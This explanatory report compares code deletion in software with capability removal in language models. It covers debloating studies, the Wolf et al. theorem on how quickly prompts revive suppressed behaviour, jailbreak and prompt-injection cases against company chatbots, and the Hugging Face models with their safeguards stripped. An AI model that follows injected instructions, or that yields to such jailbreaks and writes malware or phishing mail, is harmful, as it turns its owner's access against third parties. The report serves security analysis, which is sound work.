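# Whether removing capabilities shrinks an AI model's attack surface as deleting code shrinks a program's

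## Attack surfaces, capabilities and the comparison between them

Attack surface reduction makes a computer system safer by removing or disabling parts that an attacker could use. Engineers close network ports, switch off services and delete unused features, because nobody can exploit code that is gone. Developers of large language models have tried something similar. They train a finished model to lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject, keep that subject out of its training data, or build a small model for a single job, hoping that an attacker who gets past the other defences will find nothing useful. The comparison may not hold, because a neural network has no separate piece of code for each capability.

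Deleting unused code from a mail server shrinks its attack surface. Many mail servers include Sieve, a small scripting language in which users write rules for sorting their incoming mail. Open-Xchange's *OXDC-ADV-2026-0003* (2026), a security advisory for the mail server Dovecot, lists several flaws in the Sieve code. The most severe, rated 9.1 out of 10, lets anyone with a valid account corrupt memory during mail delivery by using a script that edits message headers, and may let them run their own code. Another flaw is in ManageSieve, the service through which users manage their scripts remotely. Open-Xchange issued fixes, but it also listed the options of disabling the header-editing extension and disabling ManageSieve if users do not need it. An administrator whose users write no scripts can uninstall Sieve entirely. No flaw in the Sieve code can then be exploited on that machine, including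 flaws nobody has found yet, and the users lose nothing.

Suppose a shop runs its customer-service assistant on a general-purpose language model. The job calls for courteous prose and a grasp of the returns policy, but the model can also write malware, which the shop has no use for. Milder cases have already embarrassed real companies. According to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, somebody talked the shopping assistant on Gap's website into discussing sex toys and Nazi Germany. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how developers found that Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, could write Python code, and two of them then wired it up as a free programming assistant. By Gizmodo's account, Chipotle responded by changing the interface so that outsiders could not use the bot this way again. The change blocked a route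 to the ability without removing the ability from the model. The shop with the malware-writing assistant might prefer to do what the mail administrator did and remove what it doesn't need.

### What counts as attack surface

Natalie Silvanovich works on Project Zero, the Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Silvanovich's *Small Is Beautiful* gives the working engineer's definition of an attack surface: basically everything an attacker can manipulate. Howard, Pincus and Wing developed the idea more carefully in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, where they proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs. They pointed out that a bug count leaves out the bugs nobody has found, and an attacker may exploit one of those.

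*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) defines a system's attack surface as its entry points, exit points, channels and untrusted data items. Entry points are the pieces of code that receive data from outside the system, and exit points are the pieces that send data out. An entry point can be indirect. If a web server's login function passes a password to an authentication module, the module is also an entry point, even though no outsider calls it directly. Channels are the connections through which an outsider reaches the system, such as network sockets. Untrusted data items are stored data, such as files, cookies or database records, that both the system and an attacker can access, so an attacker can write something for the system to read later.

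The items do not count equally. Manadhata and colleagues weight each one by a ratio, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker must spend to use it. A piece of code that runs with full administrator rights has a high damage potential, and one that only a logged-in user can reach demands more effort. They applied the method to two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. A connection open to any stranger on the network counted as 1, and a local connection that requires an authenticated account counted as a quarter. Courier had two of the open kind and one local, for a score of 2.25 on channels. Cyrus scored 3.25, and the whole difference was one extra port, on which users edited their Sieve scripts. Close that port and the two servers tie. (Cyrus had the smaller surface on the other two measures, code and stored data, so the port did not make it the worse server overall.)

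Two years later the US National Vulnerability Database listed a buffer overflow in the Sieve component of later Cyrus versions that let local users run their own code (*CVE-2009-2632*). This proves little about the metric, which does not predict bugs. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) states that a program with a large attack surface can have good code and one with a small surface can have bad code. It argues for shrinking the surface because all large software ships with flaws, some of them unknown. A smaller surface makes those flaws harder to exploit and limits the harm when someone succeeds, so shrinking it complements fixing bugs. The paper uses the metric only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of the same program. A model before and after it loses a capability is at least a pair of similar systems.

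Later work broadened the definition of an attack surface. *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces (2021)* sorts the components of an attack surface by where attacks come from, what they target and how they work, so the surface includes what an attacker can target through an entry point as well as the entry point itself. The broader definition is more useful for language models, so this report uses "attack surface" to mean the parts of a system that an attacker can reach and use, which are its entry points and what the attacker can trigger through them.

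### What a model is, and what it means to take something out of one

A language model consists of its weights, which are a very large collection of numbers, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict how a given text continues. Developers set the weights mostly through pretraining, in which the model predicts text from an enormous body of writing and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights after each error. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective body of material, and developers use it to turn a text predictor into a polite assistant. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run it or train it further. A model with closed weights stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can only send it text and read the replies.

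A capability is anything the model can do under the best available method of drawing it out, whether or not the model does it in ordinary use. Assistants are trained to decline certain requests that they could fulfil. This behaviour, called refusal, leaves the capability in the model, where it can still be reached by a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around refusal. The *International AI Safety Report (2025)*, in its November 2025 update, estimated that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts.

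A developer has removed a capability if restoring it takes about as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it. If the capability no longer appears in ordinary use but someone can restore it with little work, the developer has only suppressed it. The model can do equally badly on test questions in both cases, and the difference appears only when someone makes a serious attempt to restore the capability. The work needed to restore it therefore matters more than the model's score on a test taken straight after the procedure.

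### The text box stays open

Uninstalling Sieve removes a port from the list of channels, and it also removes entry points and stored scripts from their lists. Removing a language model's ability to write malware shortens none of these lists. The shop's assistant still accepts whatever anyone types into the chat window and still reads the same order notes and help pages. The same weights process every word, and malware requests never had a separate port that could be closed.

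Removing a capability changes the worst output an attacker can get from a model. In the 2007 metric, uninstalling a feature deletes an item from the sum, while removing a capability keeps the item and lowers its damage potential. Refusal training leaves the potential damage unchanged and raises the attacker's effort, the other half of the metric's ratio. Suppressing a capability also raises effort, even though it can look like removal in a demonstration. This stretches the original definition somewhat, because Manadhata and colleagues counted only the work of gaining access rights as effort, and a jailbreak is a different sort of work.

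In ordinary software, the closest equivalent to removing a capability may be withdrawing privileges. Engineers often run a program under an account with few rights, so that an attacker who takes it over cannot do much. Silvanovich does not count this as attack surface reduction in the strict sense and recommends it to people who cannot reduce the surface itself. On that strict reading, removing a capability from a model never shrinks its attack surface. It might under the wider definition, which counts what an attacker can set off. Under either definition, an assistant that cannot write malware under any prompting is safer to put on a website than one that can.

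Howard and colleagues describe a system's vulnerabilities as everything the system can actually do, minus everything its designers intended it to do. For the shop's assistant, that difference includes writing malware, Python and essays on Nazi Germany, along with much else that no one has written down. An administrator can read the list of a mail server's features and ask whether anyone needs each one. Researchers have automated much of this work as debloating, the removal of unnecessary code from applications, and Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani (2024) survey 48 publications on it in *Sok*. A model comes with no list of features, so this part of the comparison with software is harder to apply. Even in ordinary software, Silvanovich notes, vendors sometimes decide to turn a feature off and then find it too closely tied to the rest of the software to do so.

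### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can reach

How much it helps to lower the damage potential depends on what damage the attacker wants to do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. A coarser classification is enough for the comparison with deleted code.

Some attackers want a harmful output, such as malware or dangerous instructions, to use elsewhere. They use the model as a source of expertise, and removing capabilities directly targets this kind of attack.

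Other attackers want to control the model's actions. Madgula (2026), in *Are Chatbots A Backdoor To The Next Big Hack?*, reports that attackers hijacked a number of high-profile Instagram accounts in June 2026 through Meta's AI support assistant. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire tested customer-service chatbots and earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting their flaws. Many such bots will email a customer a transcript of the chat. By forging a sender's address and typing a simple instruction, De Ceukelaire got bots to send other people what amounted to phishing emails from the company's own trusted address. The bots needed only the ability to write an email and permission to send it, so a model with no knowledge of malware would have sent the same emails. Deleting the transcript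 feature would have stopped them, but that is ordinary software deletion in the tools around the model.

Howard and colleagues distinguish an attack's targets, which the adversary aims to control, from its enablers, which the adversary uses to reach them. For someone who wants malware, the model's ability to write it is the target. For someone who wants to send email in a company's name, the model's capabilities are enablers, and removing one helps only if the attack cannot succeed without it.

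Some attackers also want a wrong answer, such as a spam filter passing their spam or an assistant quoting a refund policy the shop does not have. Vassilev's slides on NIST's scheme list this as an integrity violation, which means causing the model to produce incorrect output. They also list disruption of the service and extraction of facts about the training data, neither of which depends on what the model can do. In an integrity violation, the owner cannot remove the capability under attack, because the model is there to provide it. A model that does only one thing might be harder or easier to mislead than one that does everything. This cannot be determined from the definitions, so it takes experiments to find out.

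An attacker's access to the model matters as much as their goal. Many attackers can only send prompts and read the replies, and the company running the model can filter both or close the account. These attackers rely mainly on jailbreaks.

An attacker may instead reach the documents or tools that the model reads from, without ever having to speak to the assistant. They leave text in a web page, an email or the notes field of an order, and wait for the assistant to read it while working for someone else. If the model follows the planted text as an instruction, that is a prompt injection. In the 2007 terminology, the web page is an untrusted data item. The attack is valuable because it runs with another person's permissions.

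An attacker who has the weights is in the strongest position. They can run the model without filters or monitoring, alter the weights directly, and fine-tune the model on any material they choose for as long as they can pay for the computing. They can also train away refusals, so the model's resistance depends mainly on whether a capability was removed or only suppressed, a difference that someone with only a chat window might never notice. Access to capable models' weights is not rare. The *International AI Safety Report* judged that open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Having a copy of the weights does not by itself give an attacker control of another company's assistant. They still have to get text in front of the deployed system, but they can practise on their private copy first.

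Whether removing a capability shrinks a model's attack surface therefore depends on the attacker's aims and level of access. Removal helps against a given attack only if the attack needed that capability and the attacker cannot easily get it back by clever prompting, supplying the missing information or retraining the model. The owner will also want to know which other abilities the model would lose. When the mail administrator removed a feature that no user had asked for, the rest of the server ran as before.

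## What deleting code does for a program's security

Sieve is easy to remove because it comes as a separate package. Most of the code a user could do without is mixed in, unmarked, with code the user needs, so debloating tools have to tell the two apart.

*On-the-fly Code Activation for Attack Surface Reduction* (Porter, Khan and Pande, 2021) cites a measurement of GNU libc, the library of common routines that nearly every Linux program loads. Applications on a typical Ubuntu desktop never use about 95% of it. No user needs that code, but other code is surplus for some users and essential for others. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image program's support for obsolete file formats. A debloating tool can work out on its own which library routines a program never calls, but a person has to specify which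 file formats an office still uses.

### How debloating works

Nearly all the tools that Brown and colleagues surveyed follow the same steps. The user lists the features to keep, often as sample commands, and gives the tool this list along with the program. The tool works out which code those features need and deletes or blanks out the rest. The user then tests the result and, if it doesn't work properly, corrects the list and starts again.

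The hard step is working out which code the features need, and there are two main ways to do it. One is static reachability analysis, which examines the code without running it. It starts at the function where the program begins, follows every call that function could make, and repeats this for each function called. Any function it never reaches can be deleted. The other is to run the program on sample inputs, record which functions execute, and delete the rest.

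An invented image converter has eight functions, and its owner only ever converts PNG files. The converter can also read an old fax format, and the function that unpacks fax data contains a buffer overflow. An attacker who sends a specially made fax file can write past the end of the memory set aside for the data and take over the program. The table shows the converter's call graph (which functions can call which) and what each method would do with it.

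| Function | Can call | Static reachability | Recorded runs | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | `convert` | keep | keep | keep |
| `convert` | `read_png`, `read_fax`, `write_png` | keep | keep | keep |
| `read_png` | `report_error` | keep | keep | keep |
| `write_png` | nothing | keep | keep | keep |
| `report_error` | nothing | keep | delete | keep |
| `read_fax` | `unpack_fax` | keep | delete | delete |
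| `unpack_fax` (vulnerable) | nothing | keep | delete | delete |
| `self_test` (nothing calls it) | nothing | delete | delete | delete |

Static analysis deletes only `self_test`. The function `convert` calls `read_fax`, and nothing in the code rules out a fax file as input, so the overflow remains. Recording runs on a few dozen PNG files and deleting the functions that were never called removes the fax functions and the overflow with them. It also removes `report_error`, because none of the sample files was damaged. When a damaged file does arrive, the program will call a function that no longer exists.

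Some tools improve on plain static analysis by fixing the owner's choices in advance. If the owner always starts the converter with a "PNG only" setting, a compiler can treat that setting as a constant, prove that `read_fax` is never called, and remove both fax functions while keeping the error report. Brown and colleagues note that this works only for reducing a program to a single configuration.

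Deleting `unpack_fax` makes the converter safer on four conditions:

1. Someone, or some tool, can locate the code that belongs to the fax feature.
2. The features the owner wants do not depend on that code.
3. The code stays gone while the program runs.
4. An attacker cannot rebuild what the code did from the code that remains.

Even when all four hold, deleting code doesn't fix bugs in the code that remains. If the overflow had been in `read_png`, none of the methods in the table would have removed it.

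### What came out of four web applications

In *Less is More*, Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019) measured how deleting code affects the security of four widely used web applications: phpMyAdmin (database management), MediaWiki (wikis), Magento (online shops) and WordPress. They selected 69 of the applications' most severe vulnerabilities reported since 2013 in the public CVE catalogue and traced each to the lines of code responsible.

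The researchers turned 46 online tutorials into 302 scripted tasks to find out which code people need. They also ran a web crawler, a vulnerability scanner and a program that clicked and typed at random for 12 hours in the role of each type of user. They recorded every line that ran on the server, then tried two ways of deleting unused code. One removed only files in which no lines had run, and the other also removed unused functions from the remaining files. Each deletion left a placeholder that would stop the application and log the event if anything called it.

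Deleting whole files cut the code by 33.1% on average, and deleting functions as well raised this to 46.8%. The largest cut from deleting files alone was 64.5%, or 393,000 lines, in one version of Magento. Much of the deleted code came from packages by outside developers. In the three applications that used such packages, function-level deletion removed 84% to 88% of the package code.

Function-level deletion removed 12 of 20 vulnerabilities from phpMyAdmin, 10 of 21 from MediaWiki, 3 of 8 from Magento and 2 of 20 from WordPress, for a total of 27 of 69, or 39%. Excluding flaws that the default settings already made unreachable, the total was 21 of 63. These figures are conservative because Amin Azad and colleagues counted a vulnerability as removed only if all of its code was deleted. They also tried eight working exploits on the reduced applications, and four failed.

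The results varied so much because some applications had more of their flaws in rarely used code. Several of phpMyAdmin's were in features such as exporting data as PHP arrays, which few people use. Most of WordPress's were in the code for logging in, posting and commenting, which every blog needs. All three flaws in cryptographic code survived, including one in the code that encrypts cookies, which phpMyAdmin handles on every page. Overall, deletion removed a smaller share of the flaws than of the code, so this rough comparison gives no reason to think the unused code was especially dangerous.

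Brown and colleagues distrust any count of removed vulnerabilities. Patching a known flaw usually takes less effort and carries less risk than debloating. Deletion helps with an unknown flaw only if the flaw is in code the user doesn't need, and nobody can check afterwards whether it was. The count therefore depends mainly on the user's needs and the flaw's location, and is a poor measure of the tool's quality. This is a fair objection to ranking tools by the count, but a weaker objection to deletion itself, which, as with Sieve, removes unknown flaws along with the code.

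### Finding the right code to cut

After the deletions, Amin Azad and colleagues reran the tutorials and the random clicking to check that the applications still worked. These were largely the same activities that had determined which code to keep, so the check was lenient. The researchers acknowledge that real users might need some of the deleted code.

In a stricter test, Brown and colleagues ran ten debloating tools on 20 C and C++ programs, ranging from small command-line utilities to the web server nginx and the image editor ImageMagick. On the ten more complex programs, only 22% of attempts produced a version that passed a performance test. Across all 20 programs, 90 debloated versions passed. Brown and colleagues then checked these with DIFFER, a tool they had built that runs the original and debloated programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs. It found errors or crashes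 in 25 of the 90. Of the other 65, 39 still contained features that the debloating tools should have removed.

That left 26 sound and robust programs, or 13% of all attempts. Twenty of them came from two tools that attempt only the easier job of stripping out library code the program cannot reach. Attempts to remove features that a particular user didn't want succeeded about 3% of the time. (Two of the ten tools were Brown and colleagues' own, and one of those failed to debloat a single program.)

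A program can also pass its tests and still lack code it needs. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, argue that the field has relied on imperfect proxies, using test results to measure correctness, code size to measure efficiency and gadget counts to measure security. For each of 11 programs, they instead picked one feature to keep, such as decompressing files, and two people independently cut the program down to it by hand. The two agreed closely, with an average score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Bilal and colleagues then compared the output of existing tools with the handmade versions. The table gives averages, counted in lines of code for the first four tools and in whole functions for the last three.

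| Tool | How it finds the needed code | Needed code wrongly deleted | Unneeded code wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | deletes pieces and reruns tests | 71% | 9% |
| CHISEL | deletes pieces and reruns tests | 73% | 10% |
| COV | records runs | 55% | 24% |
| COV_A | records runs, adds static analysis | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | static analysis | 5% | 85% |
| TRIMMER | static analysis | 6% | 66% |
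| OCCAM | static analysis | 0% | 80% |

The invented converter showed the same trade-off. Tools that rely on tests delete most of the code a program needs outside everyday use, while tools that rely on static analysis leave most of the bloat. Combining the methods replaced one kind of error with the other.

Much of the wrongly deleted code prevented or handled failures. BLADE stripped the sorting utility `sort` of the locks that keep several threads from changing a shared queue at once. COV stripped `mkdir`, which creates directories, of the code that reports an error when the operating system refuses the request. No test had run that code, because running it would have required making the operating system itself fail. BLADE's attempt on `rm`, which deletes files, failed partway through. BLADE removed a check that makes `rm` skip the entries for the current and parent directories, then tested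 the result, and the damaged `rm` deleted the system's directory of programs from the container it was running in.

Partly deleted features can be dangerous too. COV_A reduced the compression utility `gzip` to decompression only, but left fragments of the compression code behind. Anyone who used this version to compress a file would lose the file and get no compressed copy. Debloating can add flaws as well as remove them. Brown and colleagues mention an earlier tool whose developers had reported that it eliminated known vulnerabilities, but it later turned out to have reintroduced other old ones.

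Qian (2021), in *Reducing Software's Attack Surface with Code Debloating*, calls the extreme case the over-debloating problem. If a tool keeps only the code that the sample inputs triggered, the new program can be relied on only for those inputs, and a table listing the correct output for each sample would work as well. A useful tool has to generalise from the samples to the feature they illustrate. Qian's systems do this partly with rules of thumb about related code. They removed between 25% and 70% of the code from large programs such as the Chromium browser without, by Qian's account, affecting the programs' intended functions. Brown and colleagues got worse results from RAZOR, an earlier tool that Qian helped to build. RAZOR's versions of all ten simple programs passed the performance test, but none of the programs it produced were among the 26 in which DIFFER found no fault.

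How much code can go also depends on how open-ended the wanted feature is. Bilal and colleagues cut `uniq`, which filters out repeated lines, to 36% of its original size by hand. They had to keep 92% of `sed`, a scriptable text editor, because the feature they had chosen to keep was running a script from a file. Such a script can use any of `sed`'s editing commands, which makes it open-ended in much the same way as a language model's prompt.

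### Switching a feature off

Administrators often turn a feature off in the settings instead of deleting it. This leaves the code on the machine, and attackers sometimes find another way to reach it.

Log4j, a library that Java programs use to write their logs, had a flaw of this kind in 2021. Apache Log4j's *Security* page gives it the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker who could get a chosen piece of text into a program's log could make Log4j load code from a remote server and run it. The flaw was in a feature that looks up names in directory services while writing a log entry. The first corrected version did not fully fix it in some configurations. Administrators who could not upgrade had been advised to change a setting to turn off lookups in log messages. The SANS Internet Storm Center then relayed a warning that the setting was not fully effective, because an attacker could still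 reach the lookup by other paths through the code. The new advice for those who couldn't upgrade was to delete the lookup class from the library's file, so that no path could reach it.

Amin Azad and colleagues describe a similar case in WordPress, where attackers could exploit a flaw in a donations plugin even on sites that had disabled the plugin. Their debloating method would have deleted the plugin's code. Disabling a feature is closer to suppressing a model's capability than to removing it.

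### Building with what is left

Attackers do not always need the deleted code. They first exploited memory errors, such as the overflow in the converter, to insert and run their own code. In response, operating systems made each area of memory either writable or executable but never both, so that inserted code would not run. Attackers then turned to code already in memory, above all the functions of the standard C library. Defenders could hope to limit such attacks by deleting the functions most useful to attackers.

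Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that removing functions from a library was "no help" against an attack that calls none of them. The attack chains together snippets of two or three machine instructions each, now called code-reuse gadgets. On the x86 processors found in most PCs, many gadgets come from instructions that no programmer or compiler intended. x86 instructions vary in length and have no gaps between them, so a processor that starts one byte late will read different, equally valid instructions. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces, in which a reader can find the word "head" inside "the address". One version of the C library contained enough gadgets to carry out any computation an attacker might want, and Shacham conjectured that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would too.

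Researchers who built debloating tools began to report how many gadgets their tools removed, assuming that fewer gadgets meant a safer program. Brown and Pande tested this assumption in *Is Less Really More?* by using two tools to make 21 debloated versions of 13 software packages. The number of gadgets fell in every version. But deleting source code also changes how the compiler arranges the surrounding instructions, which creates new gadgets. In every version, about a third or more of the gadgets were new, and in 12 of the 21, most were.

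Gadgets matter to an attacker for the operations they can perform together. Brown and Pande used a list of 11 classes of operation that are enough for a practical exploit. The most aggressive reduction of libcurl, a library for transferring files, removed 40% of its gadgets but raised the number of these classes available to an attacker from nine to ten. In four of the 21 versions, the attacker gained at least one class from this list or one of two similar lists. Another version of libcurl improved when Brown and Pande deleted less, keeping support for two families of protocols. Debloating worked better on small programs, where it generally reduced what an attacker could do.

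The later comparison of ten tools by Brown and colleagues also found that debloating usually made no significant difference to what the gadgets could do. It did move them, however. In 109 of 136 debloated programs, no gadget was still at its old address, so an exploit written for the original program would fail until the attacker adapted it. This is a real obstacle, but rearranging the code without deleting any could create it too.

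Larger reductions may work better. The 2021 system by Porter, Khan and Pande keeps all of a program's code but makes most of it non-executable at any given moment. It activates functions shortly before the program needs them and deactivates them afterwards. An attacker who jumps to an inactive function crashes the program. On a standard set of test programs, the system reduced the available gadgets by 73.2% and slowed the programs by 4%. In every program they tried, it also broke a well-known chain of gadgets used to take control of a machine.

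Because that system uses static analysis to choose what to activate, it has to keep an error handler active throughout any loop in which an error might occur, even if the error is rare. Porter, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Combined Static Analysis and Machine Learning Prediction for Application Debloating*, instead trained a model to predict which functions the program was about to call. This raised the reduction to 82.5%, with a slowdown of 8.9%. When a prediction is wrong, the system checks that the program could legitimately make the unexpected call before activating the function. Both systems avoid over-debloating because the program can still use all its features. However, their security depends on the assumption that an attacker cannot tamper with the mechanism that switches code on and off, which deleted code does not need.

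Deletion worked best against code reuse in the PHP applications that Amin Azad and colleagues studied. Attackers on PHP applications build their chains from whole classes, often in outside packages. Six packages in the tested applications contained known chains. Deleting unused files removed four of these chains, and deleting unused functions removed all six. A tool can remove a PHP class as a unit because the class has its own name and file, while a snippet of two machine instructions can appear anywhere. How well deletion prevents rebuilding seems to depend on how small and how common the necessary pieces are. For a language model, those pieces may include general reasoning and any facts an attacker types into the prompt.

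## Why a behaviour that remains possible can be elicited

Refusal training resembles the Log4j setting that turned lookups off, because the ability to write malware stays in the model and some prompt may still reach it. The main argument for removing capabilities has three steps:

1. Refusal training makes a behaviour less likely without making it impossible.
2. An attacker can search for inputs that make the behaviour likely again.
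3. Therefore only a behaviour that the model cannot produce is safe from prompting.

A language model gives every possible reply a probability, and developers usually train refusals by adjusting these probabilities. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists the main methods, one of which rewards the model for good replies and penalises it for moving too far from the original model. Even if this training works perfectly, it only multiplies each reply's original probability by a positive factor, large for good replies and tiny for bad ones, so any reply that was possible before training is still possible afterwards.

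The second step is harder to establish. Attackers often do find such inputs, but that doesn't prove they always can.

### How a prompt shifts the odds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a version of the second step. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved. The two might correspond to different parts of the training data, such as polite writing and abusive writing. Before anyone types a prompt, the ill-behaved source has a small weight, α, and the well-behaved source has the rest:

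P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the whole model gives to a piece of text, P₋ is the probability under the ill-behaved source, and P₊ is the probability under the well-behaved one. A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

odds of the ill-behaved source after the prompt = odds before × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

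If the ill-behaved source would be much more likely to produce the prompt, the weight moves towards that source, and the model's reply comes mostly from it.

Suppose the ill-behaved source starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence the attacker writes is 20 times as likely under that source as under the other. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved source by 20. The table shows its resulting weight, both in this case and for a model in which training has made its starting weight a thousand times smaller.

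| Sentences in the prompt | Starting weight one in a million | Starting weight one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 76% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 98% | 6% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 56% |
| 8 | 99.996% | 96% |

The attacker passes the halfway mark at the fifth sentence with the first model and at the seventh with the second, so a thousandfold improvement in safety requires the attacker to add only two sentences. If the starting weight were exactly zero, no number of sentences would help the attacker, because zero multiplied by 20 is still zero.

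The theorem gives a prompt length that is always enough, in sentences:

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

β is the minimum average amount that each sentence adds to the logarithm of the odds. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). ε is how close the model's average score must come to the bad score that defines the ill-behaved source. In the example with a starting weight of one in a million, β is ln 20, or about 3. Setting ε to 0.1 gives (13.8 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 3, or about 5.8, so six sentences are enough.

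Some common defences force an attacker to write a longer prompt but don't block the attack. If the developer generates 100 replies and shows only the best-behaved one, this adds ln 100 to the formula, or about a sentence and a half to the prompt. A fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the text the model reads and makes good behaviour more likely, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh the refusals too.

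### Whether real models behave like mixtures

Any model can be written as a mixture of two sources, so assuming this rules out no models. The theorem also assumes that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets, so that each new sentence keeps shifting the odds between them. This second assumption could be false of a real model.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from Meta. They could not extract an ill-behaved source from a real model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. For behaviours such as agreeableness, they estimated starting weights between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. But β was between 5 and 20, so each sentence from the badly behaved copy multiplied the odds by at least about 150. About three such sentences were enough to make the 13-billion-parameter chat model behave badly,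 close to what the theory predicted. An opening instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller in the model before refusal training. From this they conjecture that refusal training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that each sentence of a hostile prompt has more effect.

Writing malware takes skill, though, and making an agreeable model disagreeable only changes its attitude, so such an experiment gives little evidence about whether a prompt can restore a skill. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this question by separating how readily a model starts a task from how well it knows the task. The paper uses Bayes' rule to derive a curve for how quickly a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called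 in-context learning. One parameter of the curve represents how much weight the model gives the task before seeing any examples, and others represent its knowledge of the task.

Arora and colleagues first trained small models on text from five artificial sources in equal shares, then trained them further on text from just one. A modest amount of this further training sharply changed the starting weight on each source but left the models' knowledge of the other four largely intact. Larger models needed more of it before examples in the prompt stopped bringing the other sources back. The researchers then compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. The assistant version had a lower starting weight on unsafe behaviours, but enough examples in the prompt still brought them out.

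Arora and colleagues describe their results as compatible with the mixture picture, not as proof of it, because several curves with no basis in Bayes' rule fitted the data about equally well. The case for removal can be made without the picture, since it rests only on the observation that suppressed behaviour came back. Without the theorem, however, an attacker has no guarantee that a suitable prompt always exists.

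### Short prompts and outside filters

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could, in theory, protect a model. For the one-in-a-million model in the table, a limit of four sentences would keep the ill-behaved source's weight to 14%. An attacker who could try ten times would still have about a 77% chance of getting at least one reply from that source. Lowering the starting weight helps only a little, because the required prompt length grows logarithmically as the weight falls. To force the attacker to write 100 sentences, the developer would have to reduce the starting weight to about one in 10^130. A shop's assistant also has to read order notes and help pages, so its owner cannot keep the input very short.

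Filters are a more serious challenge to the argument, because the theorem describes a model on its own and companies can put other software around it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and released Claude Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block dangerous ones. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the limit of what they block is still far from anything dangerous.

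In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got around these safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

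Testers had by then spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, none had found one, though the company thought someone probably would eventually. It also suspected that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and to catch successful ones through monitoring.

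This weakens the third step of the argument. A behaviour can remain possible and still be so hard to elicit that few attackers manage it, especially if the company closes their accounts after suspicious attempts. But that protection lasts only while the company runs the model itself.

### Models with their refusals stripped out

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need to find a prompt that gets past its refusals, because they can remove the refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. One is a modified version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and its maker claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The makers of another GLM-5.3 version claim that it produced working malware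 when they tested it.

These people are advertising their models, and a count of tags does not measure what the models can do. Anthropic's tests are firmer evidence. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after Anthropic's researchers removed its restrictions. In a separate set, it built working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann meant that such a model need not serve a criminal purpose, but the remark also illustrates that removing refusals leaves the model's ability to answer in place.

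In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, even without modifying the model. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, so they have an interest in the comparison. It still suggests that systems with the same underlying capability can differ greatly in how easily an attacker can elicit a behaviour.

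### When the elicited answer is poor

A jailbreak can get a model to answer a question and the answer can still be useless. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss by training Llama models to refuse questions with known answers, then jailbreaking the models and marking their answers. The questions were school mathematics problems and items from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that researchers use as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Many attacks made the answers much less useful, by up to 91%, and the loss was no smaller for more capable models. However, at least one attack caused no such loss on either set of questions, so an attacker can choose a method that avoids it.

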